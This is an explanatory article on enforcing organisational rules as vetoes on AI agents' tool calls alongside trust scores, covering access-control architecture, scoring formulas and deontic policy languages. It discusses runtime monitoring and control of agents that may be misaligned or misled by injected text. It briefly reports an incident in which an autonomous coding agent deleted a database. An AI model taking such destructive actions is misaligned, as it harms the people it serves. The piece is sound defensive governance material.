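# Organisational rules as vetoes on AI agents, and how they combine with trust scores

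## Rules, scores and the decision to let an agent act

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools as well as producing text. Organisations connect agents to customer databases, payment systems and email, so they need a way to decide whether an agent may take each action. They can compute a trust score, a number that software calculates from evidence about an agent or a person, and allow more as the score rises. They can also write rules. A rule acts as a veto when it forbids an action under a stated condition, whatever the trust score. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from exporting customer records while the person it serves is suspected of misusing company data.

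Many organisations will want both rules and trust scores, and the two can conflict over the same request. Several fields are relevant to combining them. Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, supplies most of the mechanisms. Decision analysis covers how to combine good and bad factors into one choice, and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, covers rules and their exceptions. Research on the security of AI agents is the newest of these fields and the least settled. Much of it consists of 2026 preprints in which researchers tested their designs on cases they had constructed themselves.

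### An export request

Suppose a company runs an agent that prepares reports and moves data for its sales staff. Over several months, the agent has handled hundreds of requests without a recorded error, and its trust score is well above the company's threshold for exports. An employee asks it to export the full customer dataset to a file she can download. Her account is valid, her job covers customer data, and she has made similar requests before. But a week earlier the security team changed her recorded status to "elevated insider risk", and company policy forbids exporting customer data for anyone with that status.

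Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it, deliberately or by mistake. Because the definition includes mistakes, insider-risk status is not a finding of guilt. Cognizant's *Systems of trust* (2026), a consultancy's essay and so a weak authority, argues that insider-risk programmes exist because anyone with access and autonomy can cause harm, whether or not they are hostile. The essay counts AI agents among the insiders. In the export case, though, the insider is the employee, and nobody suspects the agent.

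The employee's status is a risk flag, a recorded value that a rule can test. It is part of the organisational context, meaning the facts that the organisation holds and the agent does not, such as an open investigation, a legal hold on certain files or a person's role. The policy may therefore forbid the export even when the trust score is accurate, because the score summarises how the agent has behaved and the policy depends on the employee's status.

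### From the agent to the tool

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide autonomously and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. It excludes language models that work only from their training data and those that only retrieve documents before answering. In an agent, by contrast, the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model, and this cycle often repeats many times within one task.

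Each such request is a tool call. *AgentTrust* (2026), a preprint on intercepting agents' actions before they run, describes an action as a record with seven fields: its type, the tool's name, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw payload (such as a command or a web address), an optional session identifier and the time. For the export, the parameters would specify the customer dataset and the destination file. No field holds the employee's risk status, so a system enforcing the company's policy must fetch it from elsewhere before the tool runs.

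The standard way to make and enforce these decisions predates AI agents. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a requested action, and a policy enforcement point lets the action through or stops it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) makes both central to "zero trust", an approach to security in which no user or device is trusted just because it is on the company network. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point.

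Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, trace one request through these components for a human user, Alice, who wants to open her company's code repository. With an agent and a dataset in place of Alice and the repository, the sequence runs like this:

1. The agent issues the tool call for the export.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and sends a decision request to the decision point.
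3. The policy engine fetches the policy that applies to this requester, action and resource. A policy information point, the component that supplies facts for such decisions, returns the agent's trust score and the employee's risk status.
4. The engine finds "elevated insider risk", applies the export rule and denies the request.
5. The enforcement point returns a refusal to the agent. The export tool never receives the call.

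SP 800-207 places the enforcement point between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves it to the tool call, usually as a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server, because an agent may be allowed to read data but not to act on it in certain ways, such as sending it out or using it to place an order. In the export case, the employee and the agent can both lawfully read customer records, so a check on reading alone would not stop the export.

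*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a preprint on agents that work across several organisations, describes a design close to the example. It checks who is calling and whether the agent runs its approved setup only once, at the organisation's entry point, but it checks policy at every tool call. One policy check protects a financial aid office by refusing any read that would return more than one record, as a backstop against bulk export by a malicious insider. Because the rule runs in code, its result does not depend on the model or on how anyone words the request. The preprint also reports that some of its rules do not block every forbidden attempt, since a rule acts only on the calls it matches. For example, a rule written for database writes has no effect if the agent achieves the same result through another call.

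The one-record rule tests only the call itself, but the company's export rule depends on more than the call. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine built for such rules. Agents submit each proposed step to the engine before taking it, and policies can test both the type of action and the state of all the organisation's agents. Because the engine observes all of those agents, it can enforce information barriers, which keep data from passing between certain departments.

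Designs differ in the outcomes a decision point can return. SP 800-207 has approval and denial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds review, which sends a lawful but consequential action to a human. *AgentTrust* has four verdicts (allow, warn, block and review), and only allow and warn let the action run. Outcomes between approval and denial need care when a rule is meant as a veto. *Agentao* (2026), a preprint on software that runs agents under a permission policy, maps each call to allow, deny or a prompt for confirmation. The prompt gives no protection if the employee who wanted an export is also the person who confirms it. NIST's *Back to the Future* (2026) warns that people who face frequent approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

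The company could instruct the agent to refuse such exports, but the refusal would then depend on how the model interprets its instructions, and text that the agent reads during its work can change its behaviour. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), released in October 2026, sets out ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and they include deterministic access decisions, which give the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. NIST says of safeguards built into the model that "guardrails alone are insufficient". OpenAI, which sells agents, likewise says in its security guidance for enterprises that authorisation and policy controls must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned (pursuing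 aims their users did not intend).

All of this depends on the decision point being able to identify whose request it is handling, which it often cannot do. *Back to the Future* describes a common habit of giving agents a person's own credentials, which makes the agent and the person indistinguishable. The export rule would also fail if the agent used its own account with no link to the employee, because the decision point would identify a trusted agent but not the employee whose status it needs to check. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials and binding them to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges current standards do not yet fully meet every tenet.

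### Criteria-based and score-based decisions

SP 800-207 calls the policy engine's decision process the "trust algorithm" and classifies such algorithms in two ways.

One way access algorithms differ is in how they use the facts they receive. A criteria-based algorithm lists conditions for each resource and grants access only if all of them hold. A score-based algorithm gives each data source a value and a weight, adds up the weighted values to get a confidence level, and grants access if that level exceeds the resource's threshold. Otherwise, it denies the request or reduces the privileges, for instance by letting someone read a file but not change it.

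Algorithms also differ in whether they consider a subject's history. A singular algorithm judges each request by itself, which is quick but can miss an attacker who stays within the permitted role. A contextual algorithm also considers the subject's recent behaviour. NIST's example is a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. If the count suddenly passes 100, a contextual algorithm may send an alert, while a singular one may treat them as a series of permitted requests. The drawback of a contextual algorithm is that the engine must keep up-to-date information on every subject.

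The two distinctions are largely independent, so the export request could meet any of four kinds of algorithm.

| | This request alone (singular) | Recent history as well (contextual) |
|---|---|---|
| **All conditions must hold (criteria-based)** | Allow if the employee's role covers the dataset and she has no elevated-risk flag | The same conditions, plus one on history, such as a daily limit on records |
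| **Weighted total must pass a threshold (score-based)** | Add up attributes of the request, such as a known device and normal working hours | Add the agent's clean record and the employee's usual behaviour to the total |

NIST uses "contextual" to refer to the subject's history of requests, whereas organisational context covers facts such as an open investigation, which may not appear in that history. The company's veto doesn't depend on request history, so a singular, criteria-based algorithm can enforce it, provided the engine looks up the flag at the moment of the request.

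NIST leans towards contextual algorithms where the infrastructure permits them, and says the contextual, score-based kind adapts faster than static policies that administrators change by hand. Bradatsch and colleagues set criteria-based methods aside because they are already proven and well defined. NIST's argument about speed is weaker for the export rule, because the flag it tests can change within minutes even if the rule's wording stays fixed for years. However, the rule treats an export of ten records the same as an export of the whole dataset unless someone writes the difference in.

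### What a trust score measures

People use "trust" for at least three different things. A sales manager may trust the agent, meaning that they feel comfortable handing work to it. The agent may be trustworthy, meaning that it actually completes its tasks correctly and within its limits. And a program may compute a number and store it in a field named "trust". The three may not match, since the manager may be too easily impressed and the number may be based on evidence that has little to do with exports. "Trust score" means only the computed number.

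Bradatsch and colleagues show how much judgement goes into a trust score. They collected 29 attributes that a company could use, including the usual access time, the state of a device's software and the protection of the communication channel. In their simplest version, each attribute that meets its target adds its weight to the score; in their example, a correct password adds 5. Security experts are meant to set the weights, which vary between companies, so two companies could correctly compute different scores for the same user from identical evidence.

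It also matters who or what is being scored. Bradatsch and colleagues compute trust in the user, the device and the channel separately, because any one of them could do damage if compromised. They consider both adding the scores into a single total and holding each to its own threshold. The export request raises the same choice, since it involves an agent as well as an employee. Under a single total, months of good conduct by the agent could offset doubts about the employee.

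### What makes a rule a veto

The company's export policy, "no exports while the requester has this status", is a normative rule. It states, on someone's authority, what may or must be done, and doesn't predict what the requester will do. By contrast, "employees with this status leak data more often than others" is a claim that evidence can support or refute, and it could reasonably be used in a score. If an employee showed that she was harmless, the company would have a good reason to clear her flag, but the prohibition would stand until someone with the authority did so.

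NIST's *Glossary* for its zero trust practice guide comes close to this idea when it defines policy as statements, rules or assertions that specify "the correct or expected behavior of an entity". "Expected" can mean either predicted or required, and only the second sense is normative. SP 800-207 is more specific about authority. It makes the custodians of the data and those responsible for the business processes that use it jointly responsible for setting the minimum requirements for access to a resource.

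Not every normative rule works as a veto once it is in software. Suppose the company gave the elevated-risk flag a large negative weight in the trust score. An agent with an ordinary record would fall below the threshold and the export would stop, as it would under a veto, but an agent with an outstanding record might stay above the threshold and export the data, even though nothing about the employee had changed. Decision analysts call a method compensatory when strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. A veto is non-compensatory because once its condition holds, good evidence elsewhere cannot override it. The company could set a penalty too large for any present record to outweigh, but that protection would last only until someone added a new source of positive points or lowered the threshold.

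*Agentao* shows one way to keep a prohibition from being weighed against other factors. Its policy has several layers, from hardline safety checks through restrictions for a particular run to ordinary rules and default settings. Some operations are denied before the ordinary rules are evaluated, so a broad permission in a lower layer cannot override the denial. *Agentao* uses this order to settle conflicts between rules, not between a rule and a score, but the same order would work for both.

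*Agentic-ZTA* (2026), a preprint that divides zero trust decisions among several AI agents, takes a different approach. Under its sample instructions, the agent responsible for data access policy assigns a low trust score, between 0 and 1, when it detects a policy violation, and passes that score to the policy engine. The agent's reply also includes a yes-or-no field for whether access is permitted. If the engine treated a "no" as final, the company's export rule would work as a veto. If it combined the low score with other, high scores, the export could be allowed because the agent requesting it had a clean record.

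## How trust scores for agents are computed

Before a policy engine can compare a trust score with a threshold, software has to turn a mixed set of records into one number. *Trust Quantification on Zero Trust Architecture* (Nam, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 50 studies, splits that work into three stages: collecting observations, converting them into comparable values, and combining those values with a model. In the second stage, the same data can yield different trust values depending on how a designer scales it.

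For the export request, suppose the company uses four signals, each running from 0 to 1:

- history: how reliably the agent has completed past tasks
- identity assurance: how sure the company is of which agent is calling, and for whom
- runtime integrity: whether the agent is running its approved model, instructions and tools
- insider risk: the company's estimate for the employee, where 1 is the highest risk

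The trust score T is a weighted sum of these, and the company allows the action if T exceeds 0.7:

T = 0.4 × history + 0.3 × identity assurance + 0.2 × runtime integrity + 0.1 × (1 − insider risk)

The formula and its weights are only an illustration, but several published designs have the same shape.

### Choosing and scaling the signals

Designers choose signals to suit what they are scoring. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) scores skills, which are packaged capabilities that an agent can load. It uses four signals: who published the skill, what the skill does, how widely people have adopted it, and its record of past vulnerabilities. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) scores the agent itself on recent behaviour, other agents' assessments, past performance and compliance with policy. *AgentAudit* (2026) computes ten component scores for an agent,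 including scores for planning, memory, tool selection and security.

Each signal then needs a scale. In the skills design, publisher identity runs from 0 for an unsigned skill by an anonymous author to 1 for a skill that a verified organisation has signed and others can rebuild from source. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* compares each of an agent's latest actions with the expected action and averages the similarity. Bradatsch and colleagues also allow for partial fulfilment, so a login at the user's normal hour can get full weight and one further from that hour can get less.

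The company could scale identity assurance in a similar way, giving 1 to an agent that has its own credential bound to the employee's identity and 0.5 to an agent that shares a credential with other software. The 0.5 is a choice, and the mathematics would also allow 0.3.

### Estimating reliability from a track record

An agent's history is harder to scale, because the company starts with counts of good and bad outcomes. The plain success rate would give an agent with one clean task a score of 1.0, the same as an agent with a thousand clean tasks. A common remedy is the beta reputation system. *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media* (2021) describes it as Jøsang and Ismail's proposal for rating sellers from buyers' yes-or-no verdicts.

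*Trust beyond reputation* (2011) sets out the derivation. Treat each task as an independent trial that succeeds with some unknown probability p. Before any evidence arrives, assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(1, 1), a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1. Each success adds 1 to the first parameter, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The mean of a beta distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, which gives:

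history = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

An agent with no record has a trust score of 0.5, and one clean task raises it to 0.67. Eighteen clean tasks give 19/20, or 0.95. Six clean tasks and two failures give 7/10, or 0.70.

The sales agent has handled hundreds of requests without a recorded error, but a task that nobody checked is poor evidence of success. Suppose the company counts only the tasks that a person reviewed, and the agent completed all eighteen of them without errors. Its history score is then 0.95.

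The mean doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 189 clean tasks and nine failures also scores 0.95, but the company knows far more about it than about the agent with eighteen clean tasks. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore also keeps the sum of the two parameters as a measure of certainty. The sum is 20 for the agent with eighteen clean tasks and 200 for the one with 189.

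Bradatsch and colleagues compute a similar score with subjective logic, a way of reasoning that separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1, and with no prior knowledge the score is belief plus half the uncertainty. The beta estimate can be written in this form. Eighteen clean tasks give a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, so the score is again 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

The independence assumption is hard to justify for AI agents. A new model version can change p suddenly, and a single malicious document can make an agent fail on every task that uses it. Tasks also differ, so eighteen good sales reports may be weak evidence of how well the agent will handle exports.

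### Adding up and comparing with a threshold

Take the employee as she was before the security team flagged her, with an insider risk of 0. If the agent's identity and runtime checks both pass in full, the calculation is:

| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Identity assurance | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Runtime integrity | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
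| 1 − insider risk | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| **T** | | | **0.98** |

The total is well above 0.7, so the company allows the export. But the formula is more lenient than it looks. With the other three signals at their best, the agent with two failures in eight tasks scores 0.88, and an agent with no record scores 0.80. A poor history alone can block an action only if the history score falls to 0.25. The insider-risk term can change the total by at most 0.1, so even the highest risk would not block this export.

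The skills design gives publisher identity and behaviour a weight of 0.3 each because the tool and the skill's author control them most directly. Community and history get 0.2 each because they take time to build up. *AgentAudit* puts most weight on following instructions and on tool correctness, because a failure in either makes everything after it useless.

In *Agentic-ZTA*, each AI agent that assesses a request returns a trust score and a confidence. If none of the core agents has denied the request outright, the software averages the scores, weighted by confidence, so the weights vary with each request. A score of 0.9 with confidence 0.9 and a score of 0.4 with confidence 0.3 average to about 0.78, where a plain average would be 0.65. A wrong score therefore distorts the average more when it is reported with high confidence.

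In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation between language models, the assessing model chooses the weights. It must use the same weights for every counterpart within one assessment, which keeps those scores comparable, but different assessors may use different weights.

The company also chooses the threshold. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 would disqualify the agent with two failures. *Agentic-ZTA* sets a separate threshold for each zone of the network. Bradatsch and colleagues found that most earlier work used a fairly static threshold with little explanation, and they propose calculating it from the risk of each request. For instance, if the server runs outdated software, the required level is 10, so the 5 points for a correct password are not enough. They tested only the method's speed, using dummy values for the attributes and weights, and found that calculating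 the threshold for each request made decisions 7 per cent slower.

### An additive score with multipliers: KYA

The preprint *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source package called Know Your Agents. The package keeps a risk score for an agent's configuration, where higher is worse, and a trust counter for whoever is acting, where higher is better.

The risk score builds on AIVSS, the security foundation OWASP's system for scoring agent risks. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, shows how AIVSS works. An assessor starts from the standard severity score for a software vulnerability and combines it with ratings of ten agent properties, such as autonomy, tool use and memory. For one threat in a multi-agent deployment, the ten ratings add up to 5.0 and the final score is 6.7.

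KYA likewise starts by adding points. Every agent gets 5, plus 4 for each tool that can write data and 8 for each tool that needs administrator rights. An agent that runs without human oversight gets another 30, while one that needs a human in the loop gets no extra points. KYA counts only the highest data sensitivity value that applies, because an agent that handles health records is high-stakes whether or not it also handles internal memos. It adds up the values for technical powers, because an agent that can both execute code and open a command shell is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these.

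Some combinations are worse than the sum of their parts, so KYA then multiplies the total:

risk = min(100, sum of points × min(2, product of multipliers))

An agent that executes code and also takes input from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, for example, because an attacker might use the prompt to run code. No multiplier can be below 1, so a combination never lowers the score. Two caps limit the combined multiplier to 2 and the final score to 100. KYA sorts the results into four bands: low, medium, high (from 60) and critical (from 85). Agents in the critical band need explicit approval.

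Misbehaviour at runtime can add up to 50 more points. KYA counts each kind of incident, by default over 24 hours, and adds its weight times log₂(1 + count), so each repeat adds less than the one before. Quadri says that one out-of-scope tool call plus one leak of personal data counts as more suspicious than ten out-of-scope calls. This is true only if a leak weighs more than roughly two and a half times as much as a call, because ten calls count about 3.5 times as much as one.

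The multipliers apply only to agents' configurations. The trust counter is much simpler and covers human users, agents and service accounts (the accounts that automated jobs use). Each starts at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. By default, KYA deducts 2 points for a refused tool call or a blocked action, 3 for trying to use a tool that isn't on the agent's approved list, 10 for a data leak and 15 for trying to access another customer's data. Points return over time. A user, agent or account counts as risky below 40 and as blocked below 15. Starting from 50, it takes twelve attempts to use unapproved tools, or three to access another customer's data, to fall below 15. None of these deductions applies when the security team flags an employee.

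Quadri's evaluation tests the software better than it tests the point values and multipliers. In the largest test, KYA blocked or flagged 1,068 of 1,200 adversarial prompts (89 per cent), though flagged actions still ran. That test measured detection, so it gives no evidence that a write tool deserves 4 points rather than 8. Quadri also scored six constructed agents with and without the multipliers. The multipliers moved two of them up a band, including one that went from 63 to 94, but six invented cases cannot establish whether the new bands are right.

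Quadri also scored an agent reconstructed from public reports of a 2025 incident at the coding company Replit, in which an autonomous agent deleted a database. The reconstructed agent scored 91, in the critical band. He calls this a single data point, and says that the weights come from expert judgement, governance literature and red-team tests, and have not been calibrated against real incidents.

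The worked example shows how hard such scores are to check. Quadri gives a loan-review agent a score of 77 twice, but describes it once as running without human oversight (30 points) and once as partly supervised (10 points). In the unsupervised version, the points he lists add up to 68, which the 1.25 multiplier would raise to 85. Unless some unlisted credit applies, the agent should be rated critical rather than high.

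### A risk score followed by an intent check

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for governing the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. It includes a risk score for individual requests. They argue that existing access rules test attributes one at a time or in fixed combinations, so they miss risks that arise from how the attributes interact. For example, an agent emailing financial projections to an outsider at an odd hour is suspicious, even though it uses the same permission as it would for an ordinary email.

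The trust score combines four factors: how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to undo, how far the request departs from the agent's normal behaviour, and how well it fits the agent's assigned task. The organisation sets the weights. A bank might give the most weight to reversibility, while an agency with classified files might give more to data sensitivity.

When a request gets a high score, a small language model first compares it with the written description of the agent's task. This check comes before human review because human review is slow, and an attacker could wear reviewers down with a flood of requests. The model has to run outside the agent's context, since text that misled the agent could otherwise mislead the model as well. If the request fits the task, the action may go ahead with extra logging. Otherwise, the system denies the request or passes it to a person.

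The check runs only when the combined score is high, so it might miss a request that plainly falls outside the task but looks harmless on the other three dimensions. In the export case, the score would probably be high enough to trigger the check, because the data is sensitive and nobody can take back a downloaded file. But the request would still pass, because the agent is meant to move customer data for sales staff, the employee has made similar requests before, and neither the score nor the check depends on her status.

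Kurtz and Krawiecka give no values for the weights or thresholds and report no tests. As of March 2026, they present the model as a research agenda and say it needs controlled trials before anyone can choose these values with confidence.

### Where scores are useful

A company with hundreds of agents cannot review them all equally, but even rough scores help it rank them and decide which to review first. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores a simulated inventory of 17 agents at a financial firm, giving 35.2 to an agent that executes trades and 1.8 to one that retrieves internal data. These two agents would stay in the same order even if the weights changed considerably.

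Trust scores also allow graded oversight. Nam and colleagues note that a system can respond to a middling score by restricting privileges or asking for further authentication. A company could let agents scoring above 0.9 work with occasional spot checks, and have a person review each export by agents scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. A yes-or-no rule would need a separate condition for each level of oversight.

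The best argument for scores is that they can use evidence too weak to justify a rule. KYA, for example, counts irrelevant and unsupported answers, though no sensible company would block an agent over one irrelevant answer. It gives them a small weight because false alarms are common. Quadri reports that unsupported answers often increase hours or days before operators discover that an agent has changed.

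### Where scores fall short

Trust scores lag behind changes in an agent's behaviour. Suppose a faulty update makes the sales agent fail every task, while it still passes its identity and runtime checks. After eighteen clean tasks, the agent would have to fail 56 reviewed tasks in a row before T dropped to 0.7. The large weight on the other signals causes much of that delay, but a long record slows any score that averages over the past.

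*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a shared memory system for agents, shows the same effect even though it penalises bad behaviour more than it rewards good behaviour. Agents start with a score of 1.0, and the system blocks them from writing to the memory if their score falls below 0.3. A piece of flagged content lowers a new agent's score by 0.03, and the agent would be blocked after 27 flagged items in a row. For an agent with 500 recorded signals, the same item lowers the score by only 0.005.

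Designers can make scores react faster. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) computes an agent's new score as a weighted average of its old score and its latest result. If the old score has a weight of 0.9, an agent at 0.95 falls below 0.7 after three results of zero. A lower weight would make the score fall faster, but one unlucky result would then lower a reliable agent's score more. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* makes trust fade with time, so that past good conduct cannot hide present misconduct indefinitely. An honest agent that has had no work loses trust just as fast.

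The weights are harder to set, because more data alone does not settle them. Calibrating them requires a record of which actions caused harm, and serious incidents are rare in any one company. Even with such a record, someone must decide how much harm to accept for how much convenience. Averaging can also hide one severe failure behind nine competent scores, as *AgentAudit* acknowledges. With equal weights, nine scores of 95 and one of 0 average 85.5. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total after a severe failure. Anyone who can influence the evidence behind a score can also raise the score without becoming more trustworthy.

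The most serious limit of trust scores is insider risk. A trusted insider's past conduct has given the organisation no reason to withdraw access, so the organisation should expect to find a good history whether or not the person is about to misuse that access. All the evidence in favour of the employee's request, including her agent's eighteen clean tasks, may be accurate. But the security team flagged her last week because of other information, and more clean exports would not resolve that concern.

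## Turning a written rule into a condition software can check

The company's export rule begins as a sentence in a policy manual. Suppose the full entry reads:

> AI agents must not export customer data for employees at elevated insider risk, unless the legal department has approved the export. *Issuing authority: chief information security officer.*

A policy engine can only compare recorded values, so somebody has to translate the written rule into a test on those values. Engineers call this compiling the rule.

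Published standards don't give a company conditions that its software can check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) argues that the international standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), four related ISO standards and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework provide governance intent "but not executable runtime policy", so an organisation could satisfy such a framework while its agent runs without meaningful controls. This is a position paper with no experiment, and Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not their individual clauses. The argument is still plausible, because a standard written for every kind of organisation can't name one company's export tool or risk levels.

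### Compiling the export rule

Koch proposes rewriting each requirement as seven items: the actor, the kind of action, the protected resource, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to record and the accountable owner. The export rule fits this form well, but its exception, which Koch's scheme would include in the precondition, should be a separate item.

| Part of the rule | Wording | Data field | Test |
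|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | "AI agents" | `caller.type` | is an agent |
| Forbidden action | "export" | `call.action` | is an export |
| Protected data | "customer data" | `call.data_class` | is customer data or a kind of it |
| Triggering circumstance | "employees at elevated insider risk" | `requester.insider_risk` | is elevated or worse |
| Exception | "unless the legal department has approved" | `approval.issuer`, `approval.call_id` | legal approved this export |
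| Issuing authority | chief information security officer | `rule.owner` | none |

The tool call supplies the action and the dataset. The policy information point looks up the employee's risk status, and the legal department's records show whether it approved the export. The company should also store the issuing authority with the rule. The test does not use it, but it determines who may amend the rule and whom a blocked employee should ask.

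In pseudocode, the result is:

```
RULE export-07     owner: chief information security officer

DENY the call if
    caller.type is "agent"
    and call.action is "export"
    and call.data_class is within "customer data"
    and requester.insider_risk is not in {"none", "low"}
    and legal has not approved this call

RECORD the rule, the risk status, any approval and the time
```

The engine denies the call only if all five conditions hold. None of them includes the trust score, so no score can change the result.

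### What the wording leaves open

The pseudocode looks like a plain copy of the sentence, but whoever wrote it had to settle several points that the sentence leaves open.

Whoever writes a rule on exporting customer data must decide whether a summary counts as an export. Suppose an employee asks the agent to email her a list of the hundred largest customers, with their contact details and spending. The agent reads the data, writes the list and calls the email tool. It never calls the export tool, so a condition that checks only for that tool doesn't match. If the company instead treats any output based on customer data as an export, the agent can no longer tell her last quarter's average sale. A sensible middle position would count a summary as an export if it identifies individual customers and leaves the company's systems. The rule engine would then need to check what the email contains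 and where it is going, but the tool call may not include a field that describes the contents.

The rule also doesn't specify whose risk counts. It covers exports "for" an employee, and the pseudocode treats that employee as the person who made the request. But an unflagged colleague could request the same file and name the flagged employee as its recipient. To stop that too, the company needs a second field for the recipient's status.

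Copying the word "elevated" directly into code can also cause a mistake. Suppose the security team uses four levels: none, low, elevated and high. If a programmer tests whether the status equals "elevated", an employee rated "high" will be free to export. The pseudocode avoids this by listing the levels that do not trigger the rule. If the security team later adds a level called "severe", the rule will cover it without an edit.

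A programmer can code any of these readings, but the chief information security officer should choose between them, because each one changes what people may do. Koch calls this concern policy fidelity: whether a translated control keeps the meaning of the original or reduces a broad requirement to a misleading shortcut.

Some rules shouldn't become automatic checks. Koch's criteria favour a runtime check when the harm must be prevented in advance, the relevant facts are visible before the action, the rule is clear-cut, and mistakes are hard to undo. The export rule fits these criteria well once somebody has settled the open points. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, so does a ban on orders to unapproved vendors. A requirement that supplier rankings stay "fair, explainable, and contestable" does not fit them well, and Koch assigns it to system design, audits and human review.

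### Prohibition, permission, obligation and dispensation

In deontic logic, a prohibition forbids an action, a permission allows it, and an obligation requires it. A dispensation releases someone from an obligation that would otherwise apply.

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, give the standard notation for the first three. O(φ) means that φ is obligatory, P(φ) that it is permitted and F(φ) that it is forbidden. Two principles connect them:

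F(φ) ≡ O(¬φ)

O(φ) → P(φ)

The first makes a prohibition the same as an obligation to refrain, and the second makes whatever is required also allowed. Leaving out its exception, the export rule becomes:

∀x (Agent(x) ∧ ActsForElevatedRisk(x) → F(ExportsCustomerData(x)))

In logic, prohibiting an action is the same as obliging an agent to refrain from it. Prohibitions and other obligations differ a great deal in software, however, because an enforcement point can make an agent refrain by withholding the tool call. A prohibition therefore compiles directly into a veto. When its condition holds, the call doesn't run, and nobody needs to check compliance afterwards.

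An obligation can't work this way. Suppose a second rule requires the agent to notify the security chief whenever it exports customer data. When the export finishes, the agent still owes the notice. The company's software must record who owes it, to whom and by when, then confirm that it arrived and raise the alarm if it didn't. The deadline is essential because without one, the software could never conclude that the agent had broken the rule, since the agent might still send the notice.

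The company could avoid some of this by rewriting the obligation as a prohibition on exporting until the security chief's system has acknowledged the notice. Exports would then stop whenever that system was down. This approach also works only for duties that can be carried out before the action, so it can't help with a duty to delete the exported file within thirty days.

A dispensation might excuse the agent from sending the notice when the export goes to the company's own auditors. It would not allow an export that another rule forbids. The legal department's approval, by contrast, creates an exception to a prohibition.

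Permissions matter because many policy engines use default denial, meaning they refuse any action that no rule expressly permits. With such an engine, the company needs one rule that permits exports for sales staff and another that forbids exports for employees at elevated risk. Without the first rule, the agent could not export anything for anyone.

### AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe a prototype called AgenticRei, which uses all four notions. It builds on Rei, an older policy language, and makes its decisions outside the language model in three steps:

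1. **Extract.** The software intercepts a tool call, or a message to another agent, and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A policy engine checks these against the rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny", along with any obligations attached to a permission.
3. **Apply.** If the verdict is "permit", the call runs and the software adds the text of any obligation to the result. Otherwise, the agent receives a notice that the call violated policy.

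In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine provided it notifies the chief information security officer. AgenticRei registers that obligation before the agent sees the result of the installation, sets a deadline and alerts someone if the deadline passes. Joshi and colleagues say the system guarantees that the obligation is registered, but not that the agent will send the notice. They have yet to settle what should count as proof that it was sent, but suggest a signed receipt from the officer's system.

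A prohibition in AgenticRei can also cover a whole class of data. In the medical example, one rule forbids agents to read protected health information. A separate file lists treatment plans and genetic test results as kinds of protected health information, so the rule covers both without naming them. For the export rule, the company could have a similar file that lists loyalty accounts and support transcripts as kinds of customer data. If it later started collecting delivery addresses, it would add one line to the file without changing the rule.

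In preliminary measurements on a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds from start to finish. The reasoning took less than 1 millisecond, and the rest was communication between programs. That is fast enough to check every tool call, though Joshi and colleagues did not report how the time grows with thousands of rules or many agents at once.

Other parts are unfinished. The prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with a list. It doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so an agent could currently pass by claiming the right issuer. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the prototype to production agent software. They demonstrate the language on five policies they wrote themselves, none of which depends on the status of the person an agent serves. The export rule would need a fact about the employee as well as the subject, action and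 resource.

### What Rego and Cedar can express

Joshi and colleagues argue that the policy languages in common use can't express much of this. They single out Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent (OPA), and Cedar, which AWS developed. The two languages' documentation supports some of their claims and contradicts others.

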